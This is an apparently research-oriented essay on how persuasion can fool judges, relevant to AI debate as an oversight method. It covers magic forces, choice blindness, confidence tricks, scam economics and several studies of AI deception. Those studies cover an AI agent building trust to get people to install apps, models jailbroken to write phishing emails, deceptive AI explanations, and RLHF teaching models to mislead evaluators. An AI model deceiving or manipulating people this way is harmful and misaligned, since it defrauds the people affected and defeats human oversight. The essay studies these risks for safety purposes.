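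A rough calculation shows what simple selection might achieve. The test statistics from the final experiment imply that the average ratings of individual sentences had a standard deviation of about 0.2 points. If the ratings of random sentences follow a bell curve with that spread, the best of a thousand should lie about 3.2 standard deviations above the average:

2.29 + 3.2 × 0.2 ≈ 2.9

That would bring a meaningless sentence close to the 3.13 that the real quotations received. The estimate assumes that someone can identify the best sentence, which would take many human ratings or a good guide model. A bell curve fitted to so few sentences may also be wrong at its extremes. But an optimizer that learned which words and rhythms worked could do better than picking from random candidates.

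### Irrelevant neuroscience and equations

Explanations are easier to judge than profundity, because one can check whether they explain anything. Deena Weisberg, Keil and colleagues relied on this in 2008 to test how irrelevant neuroscience affects people's judgments of explanations. People read descriptions of psychological findings, each followed by a good explanation or a bad one. For example, one finding was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. A good explanation is that they have trouble setting their own knowledge aside. A bad one is that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, which only restates the finding. Some versions also included a statement that brain scans pointed to particular circuits in the frontal lobes. That statement added nothing to the explanation, because some part of the brain must be involved whichever explanation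 is right.

The 81 participants without training in neuroscience found explanations that mentioned the brain more satisfying. Mentioning the brain raised ratings of bad explanations the most, from unsatisfying to about neutral. The results were similar for 22 students in an introductory cognitive neuroscience course, both before and after they took it. The irrelevant neuroscience did not impress the 48 experts, who rated good explanations lower when they included it.

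Other researchers have replicated the basic effect, although pictures of brains added little or nothing. Bennett and McLaughlin (2024) combined 60 experiments and found a small but reliable effect that varied considerably between studies. It was larger when participants could compare versions with and without neuroscience, and larger for ratings of satisfaction and understanding than for ratings of persuasiveness or mock jurors' verdicts. Irrelevant detail may therefore affect people's feeling of understanding more than their decisions, which limits what an adversary could gain from it alone.

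Kimmo Eriksson (2012) found a similar effect with mathematics. He showed 200 people with postgraduate degrees the abstracts of two real research papers, and to one abstract he added a sentence with an equation from an unrelated paper that made no sense in that context. Readers tended to rate the research more highly when its abstract included the equation, but those with degrees in mathematics, science or technology showed no such preference.

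In both studies, the people who resisted the irrelevant material knew the field it came from, which is different from being clever or suspicious in general. A neuroscience expert can see that the sentence about the frontal lobes adds nothing to the explanation, but might be as impressed as anyone by an irrelevant equation. An adversary can choose which field to draw on, so a judge would need expertise in whichever one it picks, and judges in debates would often lack it.

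### Explanations written by language models

Language models produce fluent explanations for right and wrong answers alike. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested whether people could tell from a model's explanation whether its answer was right. They used three models that are now old, with GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answering multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects and a small version of GPT-4o answering trivia. They chose questions on which the models ranged from unsure to confident, so the models answered only 50% to 63% of them correctly. Participants read each question and the model's explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was right.

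A natural measure of success is how often a person gives a right answer a higher probability than a wrong one, when both are picked at random. Guessing would score 50%. The 122 people who saw the models' ordinary explanations scored 59% to 60%. The probabilities that the models assigned to their answers, which participants did not see, scored 75% to 78%. These probabilities therefore contained useful information about the models' reliability that the explanations did not convey. On the multiple-choice questions, people mostly erred by trusting the models too much.

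In a second experiment, with 179 people, Steyvers and colleagues instructed the models to sound unsure, somewhat sure or sure in their explanations, regardless of how confident the models were. They also used explanations of three lengths. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest gave only the answer and a statement of confidence, in about nine words.

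People trusted answers more when the wording sounded surer and when the explanation was longer. The extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They ranked a right answer above a wrong one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% of the time with no explanation, a difference that appears to be due to chance.

The models also gave reasons to match the level of confidence the researchers requested. One question asked what a moving cart and a stationary cart have in common after they collide and stick together. The answer is velocity. When told to sound unsure, GPT-3.5 gave this answer but added that the carts might not be moving in the same direction, which is impossible if they are stuck together. A reader could easily mistake this invented doubt for careful reasoning.

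Wording can also help people. When Steyvers and colleagues reanalyzed existing data, counting only the responses whose wording matched the model's real confidence, people's estimates were more accurate. Participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, perhaps because knowing that a model is unsure doesn't tell someone what the right answer is.

In an experiment with 308 people, Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2025) found that adding explanations to a language model's answers made people rely more on the answers, whether correct or incorrect. People relied less on incorrect answers when the response included sources or its explanation contradicted itself, but an adversary could avoid such contradictions.

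Valdemar Danry and colleagues (2025) studied explanations that a model wrote to deceive. Nearly 1,200 people judged whether news headlines were true after reading an AI system's verdict on them. Deceptive explanations changed beliefs more than honest explanations or false verdicts without explanations did. People who scored well on a test of reflective thinking were not necessarily protected. Participants found explanations less credible when the reasons did not logically support the conclusion, so they were paying some attention to the argument. Checking the logic gives little protection against a valid argument with a false premise, because readers can detect the false premise only if they know or can find out the facts.

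None of these experiments trained a model on the participants' reactions. The longer explanations came from leaving out a request to be brief, and they still raised confidence. But developers commonly train language models on human approval, which rewards whatever makes an answer convincing.

### When conviction is the only guide

The figure of 59% means that a judge gains little by relying on conviction. Suppose that half of a set of answers are right, and that a judge accepts the half that feel most convincing. If the judge's confidence in right and wrong answers follows two bell curves of equal width, about 56% of the accepted answers will be right, compared with 50% if the judge accepted answers at random. The models' own probabilities achieved 75%, which gives 68% by the same calculation.

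The 56% figure applies to explanations that nobody had tuned to persuade. If an optimizer learned to make wrong answers feel as convincing as right ones, the judge's feeling of conviction would not help distinguish them. If it made wrong answers feel more convincing, a judge who relied on that feeling would do worse than chance.

People who distrust the feeling also need the knowledge to correct an answer they doubt. In the multiple-choice experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, participants usually chose the model's answer. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Like the students in the anchoring experiment, most of them lacked the knowledge they needed.

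The test question Rozenblit and Keil gave participants is a better guide than a self-rating, because its answer doesn't depend on how the person feels. A judge could similarly use an argument to predict a fact that neither debater has mentioned, then look it up. The opposing debater could also propose such a test. This would catch explanations that only sound informative, if the claim has consequences the judge can check. It would help less with long arguments that contain hidden flaws.

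## Magic tricks: steered choices and missed events

People can be as wrong about whether they chose freely or saw something happen as they are about whether they understood an explanation. Magicians rely on the first two mistakes and find new ways to cause them by trial and error. A performer who tries a new move sees at once whether the audience watches the wrong hand, and keeps only the versions that work. Testing on real people instead of a guide model is slow, but magicians publish and teach their methods, so others can refine them.

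Such a search can find real regularities. According to magicians, people offered a row of four face-down cards tend to take the third from the left because it is the easiest to reach. In *Subtly encouraging more deliberate decisions* (2020), Pailhès and Kuhn report that 52% of people did so, compared with the 25% expected by chance. But audiences react to a whole performance, so a magician can't easily tell which parts of it matter. In *Influencing choice without awareness* (2015), Olson, Amlani and colleagues note that magicians choose cards and spectators for such tricks arbitrarily or by rules of thumb that nobody has formally tested.

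### Choosing the card the magician wants

In forcing, a magician controls the result of a spectator's choice while the spectator feels free. Some forces make one choice more likely, while others leave the choice free but ensure it doesn't affect the result. For example, a magician puts two cards on the table and asks the spectator to point to one. If the spectator points to the card the magician wants, the magician says that card will be used. If the spectator points to the other card, the magician says it will be discarded. The same card remains either way, and the spectator never hears the other version of the instructions.

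Olson and colleagues tested a force of the first kind, the riffle force, on campuses and streets in Vancouver. A professional magician asked each participant to choose a card by glancing at one as he flipped through a deck in about half a second. He showed one card longer than the rest, probably the only one anyone could see clearly. Of 105 people, 98% chose it, and 91% of those said they had felt free to choose any card. The 98% includes a few people who named the other card of the same value and colour, which the researchers had removed from the deck.

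The magician asked 61 of these people why they had chosen the card. About half had no reason, and 19 said that they had seen only one card clearly or that it had stood out. The other ten gave explanations that had little to do with what happened. Most of them mentioned the card's bright colour, even when the card was black.

The participants were mistaken about how many cards they could have chosen, but taking the only visible card was sensible because any card would do. Some said afterwards that they had felt nervous or pressured, which may have made them more compliant, but the results barely changed when the magician acted relaxed or an assistant asked the questions.

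The force was much weaker on a computer. Olson and colleagues showed 43 students 28 rapid series of 26 cards. In each series, one card stayed on the screen for 150 milliseconds and the others for 20 to 70. The students chose the longest-shown card 30% of the time, about eight times the rate for random choice. By the end, 60% said they had noticed that one card stayed longer. These students chose it on 23% of trials, and the others on 30%. The researchers suggest that the effect was weaker because the computer version lacked the social pressure of a live trick, or because they had not found the best timing.

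The British illusionist Derren Brown created a subtler force that uses only words and gestures. The magician claims to transmit a card to the spectator's mind. While asking the spectator to imagine a screen, the magician makes a diamond shape with both hands, then pointing gestures meant to suggest the number three. Pailhès and Kuhn, in *Influencing choices with conversational primes*, tried this on 90 people in 2020, and 17.8% of them chose the three of diamonds, compared with the 1.9% expected from random choice from a full deck.

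None of the 23 people who watched a version without the cues chose that card, but this comparison group was small. Even if 5% of people normally chose the three of diamonds, there would be about a 31% chance that nobody in a group of 23 would choose it. Another study by the same team provides better support, with 15.4% of 240 people choosing the card. The cues seem to have mainly influenced which number people chose. In the first study, 38.9% of participants chose a three, but diamonds were not significantly more common than without the cues.

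Participants who chose the three of diamonds rated their freedom at 83.5 out of 100 on average, and the others rated theirs at 80. People can notice a cue without realising that it has influenced them. Nearly three quarters of all participants had noticed at least some of the gestures, and noticing them made no significant difference to the choice, but only three of the 35 people who chose a three gave an explanation related to the gestures. One of the others said they always seemed to count in threes and had picked diamonds because they hated jewellery.

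The experiment also tested the common belief among magicians that forces work better when the performer builds rapport with the spectator. The live performance was not significantly more effective than a video, although 90 people may be too few to detect a modest difference.

Magicians rarely use a force this weak, and those who do have a backup, such as a different trick, in case the spectator names another card. They can also improve their odds by performing for a group. If each of 20 people independently has a 17.8% chance of thinking of the three of diamonds, the chance that at least one does is about 98%. If they chose at random, without the cues, it would be about 32%. The magician can then ask who was thinking of that card and continue the trick with that person.

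*On the cognitive bases of illusionism* explains that magicians want spectators to decide quickly and automatically, because reflection might help them reconstruct the method. The experiments with four face-down cards support this, since the force worked less well when Pailhès and Kuhn explicitly told people that they were making a decision. A debate judge always knows they are making a decision, which should give some protection against forces that depend on habit.

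### Seeing a ball that never left the hand

Misdirection leads attention or reasoning away from how a trick is done. *Blinded by magic* (2014) explains that people often miss an action in full view because they are attending to something else. A magician can also misdirect reasoning by suggesting a false explanation. For example, making a show of rolling up their sleeves encourages the audience to think about sleeves, and spectators who have ruled sleeves out may feel they have checked for trickery.

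In the vanishing ball illusion, a magician throws a ball into the air and catches it twice, then only pretends to throw it while hiding it in his hand. In *There's more to magic than meets the eye* (2006), Kuhn and Land showed 38 people one of two videos of the trick. When the magician's head and eyes followed the imaginary ball upwards, 68% of viewers said they had seen it rise (63% in the paper's summary). When he looked at the hand hiding the ball, 32% did. People who saw the illusion vividly remembered the ball leaving the top of the screen, and typically thought someone had caught it up there.

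Kuhn and Land also tracked where people looked. On each of the real throws, 12 of the 19 people who watched the first video looked above the magician's head, where the ball was, often after glancing at his face. On the fake throw, only five looked there and 11 looked at his face. Yet most participants claimed to have watched the ball the whole time. The people who saw the illusion did not look significantly higher on the fake throw than those who didn't. Kuhn and Land conclude that the trick fooled people's conscious perception but not the system that controls their eye movements.

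The magician's gaze may matter less than this experiment suggests. *The Phantom Vanish Magic Trick* describes later studies in which the illusion remained fairly strong without misleading cues from the magician, and another in which it worked without real throws beforehand. According to *Magic and cognition*, a review of experiments on magic, the result without real throws suggests that people's general knowledge of how objects move is enough to produce the illusion. Like many visual illusions, the trick relies on an assumption that is usually correct.

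### Defending the opposite choice

Magicians' methods can also change what people believe they chose. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people which of two photographed women they found more attractive, then handed them the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* recounts that in three of the 15 trials, they used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead. Participants missed 87% of the swaps at the time, and 70% remained undetected after the experiment. Some people justified their choice with features that only the rejected face had. Johansson and colleagues called the failure to notice the swaps "choice blindness".

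People might pay little attention to a choice between two strangers' faces, so Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tried the same approach with moral opinions. They asked 160 people in a park to rate, from 1 to 9, how much they agreed with 12 statements. Some people rated general principles, and others rated current controversies, such as whether governments should be forbidden to monitor e-mail on a large scale to combat crime and terrorism. The researchers had printed some of the statements on a slip of paper lightly glued to the first page. When participants turned the page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck there, exposing reversed versions of those statements beside the participants' original ratings. In the e-mail statement, for example, "forbidden" had become "permitted".

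Participants then read three of their answers aloud and explained them. Two of the three had been reversed, and the experimenter restated each position to make sure it was clear. Participants caught 44% of the reversed answers about principles and 50% of those about current issues, including cases where they mentioned their suspicion only afterwards. 69% of participants accepted at least one reversal, and many argued coherently for the opposite of the opinion they had marked minutes earlier.

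Indifference can't explain all of this. Hall and colleagues left out neutral ratings, and the undetected reversals moved people's positions by an average of 4.4 points on the nine-point scale. People were more likely to catch reversals of their stronger opinions, but they still missed 31% of reversals when they had marked either end of the scale. People who said they generally held strong moral opinions were no better at catching the changes.

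Participants also had good reason to trust the form. They had filled it in themselves, and people misread questions or mark the wrong answer much more often than someone secretly changes their answers. Those who noticed a discrepancy usually thought they had made such a mistake, and almost nobody suspected a trick. Accepting a reversed answer in a short conversation may therefore reflect trust in a written record more than a change of mind.

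A later experiment in Argentina supports this more cautious interpretation. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) used political statements and found no change in voting intentions, although earlier work in Sweden had found one. People were also less confident in the altered answers than in the unaltered ones, even when they hadn't noticed the alteration, so some trace of the original opinion seems to have remained.

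These experiments suggest that asking judges for their reasons is an unreliable way to find exploits. A judge influenced by an irrelevant feature may sincerely give a plausible reason that didn't affect the verdict. Comparing verdicts with and without the feature is a better test, but designers can run it only if they already suspect that feature.

### Two psychics in a laboratory

Between 1979 and 1981, two young magicians deceived researchers at Washington University in St. Louis who were trying to study psychic powers. According to *Project Alpha* in The Skeptic's Dictionary, the aircraft executive James McDonnell had given the university $500,000 for the laboratory. Steve Shaw, 18, and Mike Edwards, 17, volunteered as subjects and claimed they could bend metal with their minds. They were secretly working with James Randi, a magician known for exposing supposed psychics.

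The researchers labelled spoons and measured them at the start and end of an experiment. According to IFLScience, the magicians sometimes only had to swap the labels. The measurements recorded under each label then changed although nobody had bent anything, and the researchers marked this as possible evidence of the paranormal. Another time, the magicians used a double exposure to make Edwards's face appear as a ghost in a Polaroid photograph of someone else.

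Randi had written to the laboratory at the start, warning of common ways in which subjects cheat. He advised the researchers, among other things, to keep to a fixed procedure and not let subjects change it during a test, and he offered to watch for trickery himself. They did not act on his advice until the summer of 1981. *The Project Alpha Papers* (Storm and Phillips, 2015) gives the laboratory's side. That August, Peter Phillips, the laboratory's director, and a colleague presented a paper on the pair's apparent powers, to which they had added qualifiers such as "apparently" after discussing the results with Randi. They also showed a videotape of the events, told the audience they were not claiming it showed real powers, and asked for advice.

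By then the researchers had also heard a rumour that the two subjects were tricksters. It came from Marcello Truzzi, who had overheard a conversation about the hoax and told a colleague. The colleague warned the laboratory without explaining how he knew, so Phillips treated the warning as hearsay. Storm and Phillips add that Randi sent the laboratory many recommendations but only once told it explicitly that the subjects were frauds, in a letter answering its request for advice. The researchers changed their approach after that letter.

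Under stricter controls, the pair produced no psychic effects, and the laboratory stopped working with them in 1982. According to a government memo released by the CIA, Randi revealed the hoax at a press conference on 28 January 1983. Accounts differ on how long the deception lasted. The Skeptic's Dictionary says the pair fooled the scientists for four years, through more than 160 hours of experiments, while Phillips says the deception ended in 1981. Phillips had his laboratory's reputation to defend, but the laboratory did present two papers on the controlled experiments in August 1982, before Randi went public.

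### Scientific skill and a magician's advice

The researchers' scientific training didn't prepare them for subjects who cheated. Physical objects do not try to deceive the people who measure them, so a scientist can usually assume that a labelled spoon is the same spoon as before. The measurements in the label trick could have been accurate. More precise instruments would only have made the false result look stronger, because the error came from relying on the labels to identify the spoons, which nobody regarded as part of the measurement.

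A magician would have recognised the danger and could have prevented it without guessing exactly what the two subjects planned to do. For example, permanent marks on the spoons defeat every trick that involves swapping labels. Advice on procedure is therefore more useful than an explanation of one trick, which doesn't protect the researchers against others.

Project Alpha is still weak evidence of how well such advice works. It is a single case, and Randi both wrote the advice and directed the performers, so he had an interest in their powers disappearing once the researchers followed his advice. The outcome would be more convincing if the performers had worked for someone who wanted them to succeed under the new controls.

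The sociologist Harry Collins proposed something closer to such a test in 1983. He thought having a magician present at every experiment would hinder research, and suggested that researchers instead challenge magicians to produce apparently paranormal effects under a strict procedure. The procedure is unsafe if a magician succeeds, and researchers can trust it more if several fail, though an unknown method might still defeat it. Martin Gardner, a science writer and prominent sceptic, wanted researchers to use hidden cameras and to be suspicious from the start of everyone who claims psychic powers. Phillips objected that secretly filming people would have caused trouble with the university's ethics committee. He had given the subjects freedom at first to see what they could do.

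In a debate, the opposing debater would act as the rival expert. The laboratory's experience shows that access to an expert is not enough. The researchers had Randi's general advice long before they used it, and they had to decide how far to trust a man who was openly hostile to their field. A judge would face a similar problem when a debater who is rewarded for winning accuses the other of trickery.

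### Where tricks fail

A magician usually controls the props, the timing and the angle from which people watch. Spectators also don't know what is about to happen, so they can't tell which details to check. A judge who knows the question in advance and can look up facts is in a stronger position. The card experiments resemble debate even less because no card was the right answer. Pailhès and Kuhn say that some forcing principles also work where people have stronger preferences, such as when choosing a holiday destination, but evidence can't contradict a preference the way it can contradict a belief.

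Audiences at a magic show also expect deception, which makes the tricks' success more impressive and may mean that unsuspecting people are easier to fool. Olson and colleagues told the students in their computer experiment that the task involved telepathy, because an unpublished study had found that people were more sceptical of tasks described as magic. But people at a show have little to lose by being fooled and may not try hard to catch the magician.

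Few tricks keep working on people who see them repeatedly. After 28 trials, most of the students in the computer experiment had noticed the longer-lasting card. *Perceptual elements in Penn & Teller’s “Cups and Balls” magic trick* reports that practice helped viewers keep track of the balls, though the study had only seven participants. Similarly, a judge can reread a step in a written argument that seemed convincing the first time. But magicians can perform the same trick for new audiences, and an argument can also work on many judges if each sees it only once.

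## Confidence tricks and the selection of victims

Unlike the audience at a magic show, who expect a trick, the victim of a confidence trick believes the business is real. A magic show ends within a couple of hours, but a fraudster may spend days or months on one person, adapting the story to each reply. Because the fraudster wants the victim's savings, the deception also has to withstand much closer thought than people give to picking a card.

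### A prize fight in Council Bluffs

The linguist David Maurer (1940), in *The Big Con*, described American confidence tricks based on conversations with the people who performed them. One trick, the fight store, flourished around 1900, and the gambler Ben Marks ran one in Council Bluffs, Iowa.

The trick began with the roper, the member of the gang who found the victim. He claimed to be secretary to a millionaire who toured the country with his own prize fighter and bet heavily on him. He said he resented his employer and had arranged for the fighter to fake a knockout in the tenth round. He couldn't bet against his employer, so he needed an outsider to place the bet and share the winnings. The story explained why a stranger would offer the victim easy money, which is the first thing a careful person would ask. It also discouraged checking, because anyone the victim asked about the fight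 might expose the plan.

In Council Bluffs, the victim met the millionaire, who waved cash about and called for bets, while everyone else talked about the coming fight. The gang had staged all of this, though it looked like separate pieces of evidence for the secretary's story. Buck Boatwright, who ran fight stores in Missouri and Kansas, added accomplices who placed bets and a safe where the victim could watch the stakes pile up. An assistant took the money out through a hidden door in the back, and another accomplice bet it again.

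The victim then went home to raise money. This gave him time to think and people to consult, but to get honest advice he would have had to admit that he planned to profit from a fixed fight. When he returned, the gang often asked him to hold the stakes. This must have seemed the safest possible arrangement, but someone had already swapped the bag of money for one full of paper.

In the sixth round, the millionaire's fighter struck his opponent over the heart. The man fell with blood spurting from his mouth, and the millionaire's doctor pronounced him dead. Prize fighting was illegal in most states, so everyone rushed to leave town before the police could arrest them as accessories to manslaughter. The victim had lost his bet, apparently through an accident, and he had a strong reason not to go to the police.

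Later gangs replaced the prize ring with fake betting rooms and brokers' offices. They also added a stage that Maurer calls the convincer, in which the victim first made a substantial profit, so someone who sensibly tested the scheme with a small sum first would see it work. Checking afterwards could fail too. According to CrimeReads' *The Evolution and Art of the Big Con*, victims in 1920s Denver who led police to the fake stock exchange found an empty room, because the gang had paid the police to cooperate.

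Like magicians, con men refined their methods on real people and copied whatever worked. The con man Marks started in 1867 with a street card game that brought in bets of five or ten dollars. By about 1900, an exceptional take for a fight store, a con built around a fake boxing match, was $5,000, and by 1940 a gang could take $75,000 from one person. However, Maurer's informants had reason to boast, he altered some details to protect them, and his account doesn't show how many people turned down the roper, who recruited the victims.

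### Why victims keep quiet

According to Maurer, con men and police officials agreed that about 90% of victims of the large confidence tricks never complained to the police. This figure was a guess, since nobody could count the victims who stayed silent. Some of them didn't know about the fraud. A man who lost his money in a fake betting house might think he had tried to cheat a real one and failed (Salon, 1999).

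Other victims knew they had been conned and were ashamed. In *On Cooling the Mark Out*, the sociologist Erving Goffman (1952) argued that people join a "sure thing" partly to prove that they are shrewd. The loss proves the opposite, so a victim who admits to it also has to give up his belief that he is shrewd. Sometimes a member of the gang stayed behind to console the victim, or "mark", and help him see the loss in a more bearable way. Con men called this "cooling the mark out".

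The saying that you can't cheat an honest man is false for frauds that rely on people's wish to help. Maurer repeated the saying and claimed that con men prosper only because their victims are dishonest. The saying also suits con men. Goffman noted that they ease their consciences by telling themselves that the victim is a fool who wanted illegal gains.

Complaints are therefore a poor measure of how often people are fooled, as judges' own accounts of their verdicts would be in a debate.

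### Seven principles of fraud

*Understanding Scam Victims* (Stajano and Wilson, 2011) draws seven principles from hundreds of frauds that Wilson and his colleagues recreated for the BBC series *The Real Hustle*. The presenters tricked people in front of hidden cameras, then explained the fraud and returned the money.

| Principle | How it helps the fraudster |
|---|---|
| Distraction | People who are absorbed in what interests them fail to notice what the fraudster is doing. |
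| Social compliance | People have learned not to question authority, so they obey someone who appears to be a police officer. |
| Herd | Suspicious people relax when everyone around them seems to be taking the same risk. |
| Dishonesty | People who have agreed to something illegal are afraid to seek help afterwards. |
| Kindness | Most people want to help someone in trouble, including someone who is only pretending. |
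| Need and greed | A fraudster who knows what people badly want can use it to manipulate them. |
| Time | People who believe they must decide immediately reason less carefully. |

Several of these can work together, as they do in three-card monte, the street game Marks played. The operator shuffles three cards face down, and players bet on which one is the winner. The other players are accomplices. If someone keeps choosing correctly, an accomplice places a larger bet, so that the operator can take that one instead. An accomplice may also bend a corner of the winning card, apparently to help the victim cheat, and the operator then moves the bend to a losing card. Many people think they can beat the game because they know about the sleight of hand, but this knowledge protects them only against the least important part of the fraud and may make them more willing to play.

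Stajano and Wilson stress that people fall for these methods because they are human, not because they are gullible. Their list of principles broadly agrees with research on salespeople and on postal fraud. But their material began as a television programme rather than a controlled experiment and gives no success rate for any principle. The rates could differ widely, since most people might respond to a fake police officer while very few fall for a particular investment fraud.

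### Why some fraud messages sound absurd

In one well-known email fraud, a stranger claims to need help moving a fortune out of Nigeria, promises a share of it, and then asks for money to cover a series of unexpected expenses. On a website that catalogued such frauds, 51% of the emails mentioned Nigeria and a further 34% mentioned another West African country, even though the story is so notorious that naming almost any other country would seem to work better. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, proposed that the story's absurdity helps the sender.

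Sending scam emails costs almost nothing, but each reply starts a long correspondence. The fraudster loses time on everyone who replies and later backs out. An absurd message discourages these people from replying, so a larger share of the replies come from people who will eventually pay.

Herley expressed the trade-off as a formula. Suppose the fraudster writes to *N* people, and a fraction *d* of them would pay if the correspondence continued. Each payer brings a net gain of *G*, and each correspondence with someone who doesn't pay costs *C*. If the message draws replies from a fraction *t* of the potential payers and a fraction *f* of everyone else, then

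profit = *N* × [*d* × *t* × *G* − (1 − *d*) × *f* × *C*]

For example, suppose 100 people in a million would pay, each payer is worth $2,000, and each wasted correspondence costs $20. A plausible message draws replies from 80% of the potential payers and 1% of everyone else, while an absurd one draws replies from only 40% and 0.02%.

| | Plausible message | Absurd message |
|---|---|---|
| Replies from people who will pay | 80 | 40 |
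| Replies from people who will back out | 9,999 | 200 |
| Gain from payers | $160,000 | $80,000 |
| Cost of wasted correspondence | $199,980 | $4,000 |
| Profit | −$39,980 | $76,000 |

The absurd message makes a profit even though it loses half the victims, while the plausible one makes a loss. Corresponding with everyone would lose even more. If 1% of people would pay, it would break even only if the gain from each payer were 99 times the cost of a wasted correspondence. In the example, the gain is 100 times the cost, but only 0.01% of people would pay.

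Herley's argument shows that an absurd message can be the more profitable choice, but he had no data on which messages succeed. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* suggests that many Nigerian scam emails may come from beginners who copy an old format because they lack the means for anything better, and who mostly fail. Either explanation could account for how common these emails are, so to choose between them, researchers would need to know how many replies and payments each kind of message brings.

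Even without those data, the argument distinguishes the ability to defraud someone in a large population from the ability to defraud a particular person. The absurd message in the example defrauds 40 people in a million, or one in 25,000. That is enough to make money, but the same message would almost certainly fail against any particular person. A debater usually has to convince a judge it did not choose, and profitable frauds do not show that it could do this. An argument that works on one judge in 25,000 would lose nearly every round and earn almost no reward in training. It would be more useful if the debater could recognise the rare susceptible judge and use a different argument on everyone else.

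The fight store fits neither category neatly. The roper selected the victim, but the gang then had to convince that particular person, and used evidence that might have persuaded many others.

### Language models and the cost of conversation

Herley's explanation depends on correspondence being expensive. In the example above, the plausible message becomes more profitable than the absurd one once each wasted correspondence costs less than about $8. If language models make correspondence cheap enough, fraudsters will have less reason to discourage ordinary people from replying.

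*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) examines a fraud in which workers build a friendship or romance by text over weeks or months before senior gang members persuade the victim to invest in fake cryptocurrency schemes. The researchers interviewed 145 insiders, most of them low-level workers whom gangs had trafficked into fraud compounds in Southeast Asia. In one division of about 300 people, 87% of the staff worked on finding victims and gaining their trust. They dropped people who had little money, replied rarely or kept expressing doubts. This supports Herley's general point that fraudsters ration their effort, although these workers screened people during the conversation instead of with an absurd first message.

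All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. Common uses included translating messages, improving their style and drafting replies. None reported that a model had taken over the whole trust-building stage. Cost was the main obstacle, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than automated use of the models. The researchers found their interviewees through aid organisations, survivor networks and field contacts, so these answers may not represent the whole industry.

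Other studies have examined the first message through phishing emails, which try to get people to click a link or reveal information. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, a 2026 paper, had one group rate emails written by language models and another rate phishing emails collected by APWG, an anti-phishing organisation. The model-written emails seemed more realistic and less suspicious. However, the group that rated them scored slightly lower on phishing knowledge (0.51 against 0.58), which may account for some of the difference. The ratings also don't measure how many people would have clicked.

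*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025) recorded whether 108 older volunteers in California clicked links in AI-written emails. Each volunteer received between one and three emails, and anyone who clicked a link went straight to a page explaining the study. Some people clicked, so the emails could deceive members of a group that fraudsters often target. But the volunteers received only AI-written emails, so the trial can't show whether these worked better than emails written by people. The volunteers had also agreed to take part in a study about emails, which may have changed how they read them.

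### A week with two strangers

Gressel and colleagues also compared a language model with people over a longer exchange. They told participants that the study was about online relationships and involved chatting by text with two people for a week. One partner was an AI agent that relied mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now an old model. Both partners followed similar plans for building trust, and participants were to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each. On the seventh day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app.

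Of the 22 people who finished the study, 46% (about ten) installed the app the AI recommended and 18% (about four) installed the one the human recommended. Participants also reported significantly more trust in the AI (p = 0.007), but the paper gives no significance test for the installations. Because everyone received both requests, the result of such a test depends on how many people installed both apps. The p-value would be about 0.03 if all four who complied with the human also complied with the AI, and about 0.18 if none of them did.

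The apps were also different. The human partners recommended a puzzle app and the AI recommended a productivity app, each with its own pretext, so some people may have just preferred one app to the other. The human partners were university recruits with six hours of training, not experienced fraudsters, and they had much less at stake than someone working under threat in a compound. Participants sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the AI, and some described it as an unusually good listener. They may have trusted it mainly because it was more attentive than the human partners.

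Ten of the 32 people who began the main study dropped out, and most participants came from a university community. Gressel and colleagues suggest that other people might be easier to deceive, but they did not test this. They also told participants to keep talking, whereas a real target can stop replying at any time. Installing a free app is a much smaller commitment than handing over savings, so the 46% figure does not estimate how many people the AI could defraud.

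Friendly conversation can also get past automated checks. The researchers tested three content filters on 250 simulated conversations from the trust-building stages of the fraud. The filters flagged some of these conversations, but always because of innocent remarks. One of the filters had caught 97.6% of simulated tax frauds, which contained urgent and threatening language. Checking messages one at a time is of little use when each message is harmless but their purpose is deceptive.

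Some participants briefly suspected that the AI was not human, but nearly all dismissed the thought. When it forgot a participant's name or introduced itself twice, people accepted a simple excuse. After the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly said which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, with people reinterpreting oddities they had earlier explained away. But guessing would have produced only about 11 correct answers, so most participants must have had some evidence that they made little use of while they believed both partners were people.

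## Language models trained on human approval

The developers of a language model can train it to mislead people even if they want only honest, helpful answers, because the training rewards whatever people approve of, and people sometimes approve of wrong answers.

### From comparisons to a score

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It starts with a model that can already answer questions. The model writes two answers to the same question, and a person picks the better one. After collecting many such comparisons, the developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict them. The reward model gives each answer a score, and a common formula turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

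probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives 73% and a two-point lead gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit people's choices as well as possible.

Developers then train the language model through reinforcement learning, using the reward model's scores for its new answers as the reward. People don't read most of these answers, so the reward model serves as the guide model. Developers usually also penalise the language model for moving far from its starting point, which limits the search much as a perturbation budget does.

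The reward model's only information about correctness comes from people's choices. If people like a sound proof and a proof with a hidden mistake equally, the reward model will learn to give both about the same score. If the language model writes flawed proofs more often than sound ones, training will mostly reinforce the flawed ones. An admission that the proof is incomplete may score lower than either.

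### Approval without correctness

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with human evaluators and two small models that are now old, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. One model answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) by picking one of two answers and writing an argument for it. The other wrote Python programs. A program counted as correct if it passed every test for its problem in an existing collection, which averaged 34 tests per problem.

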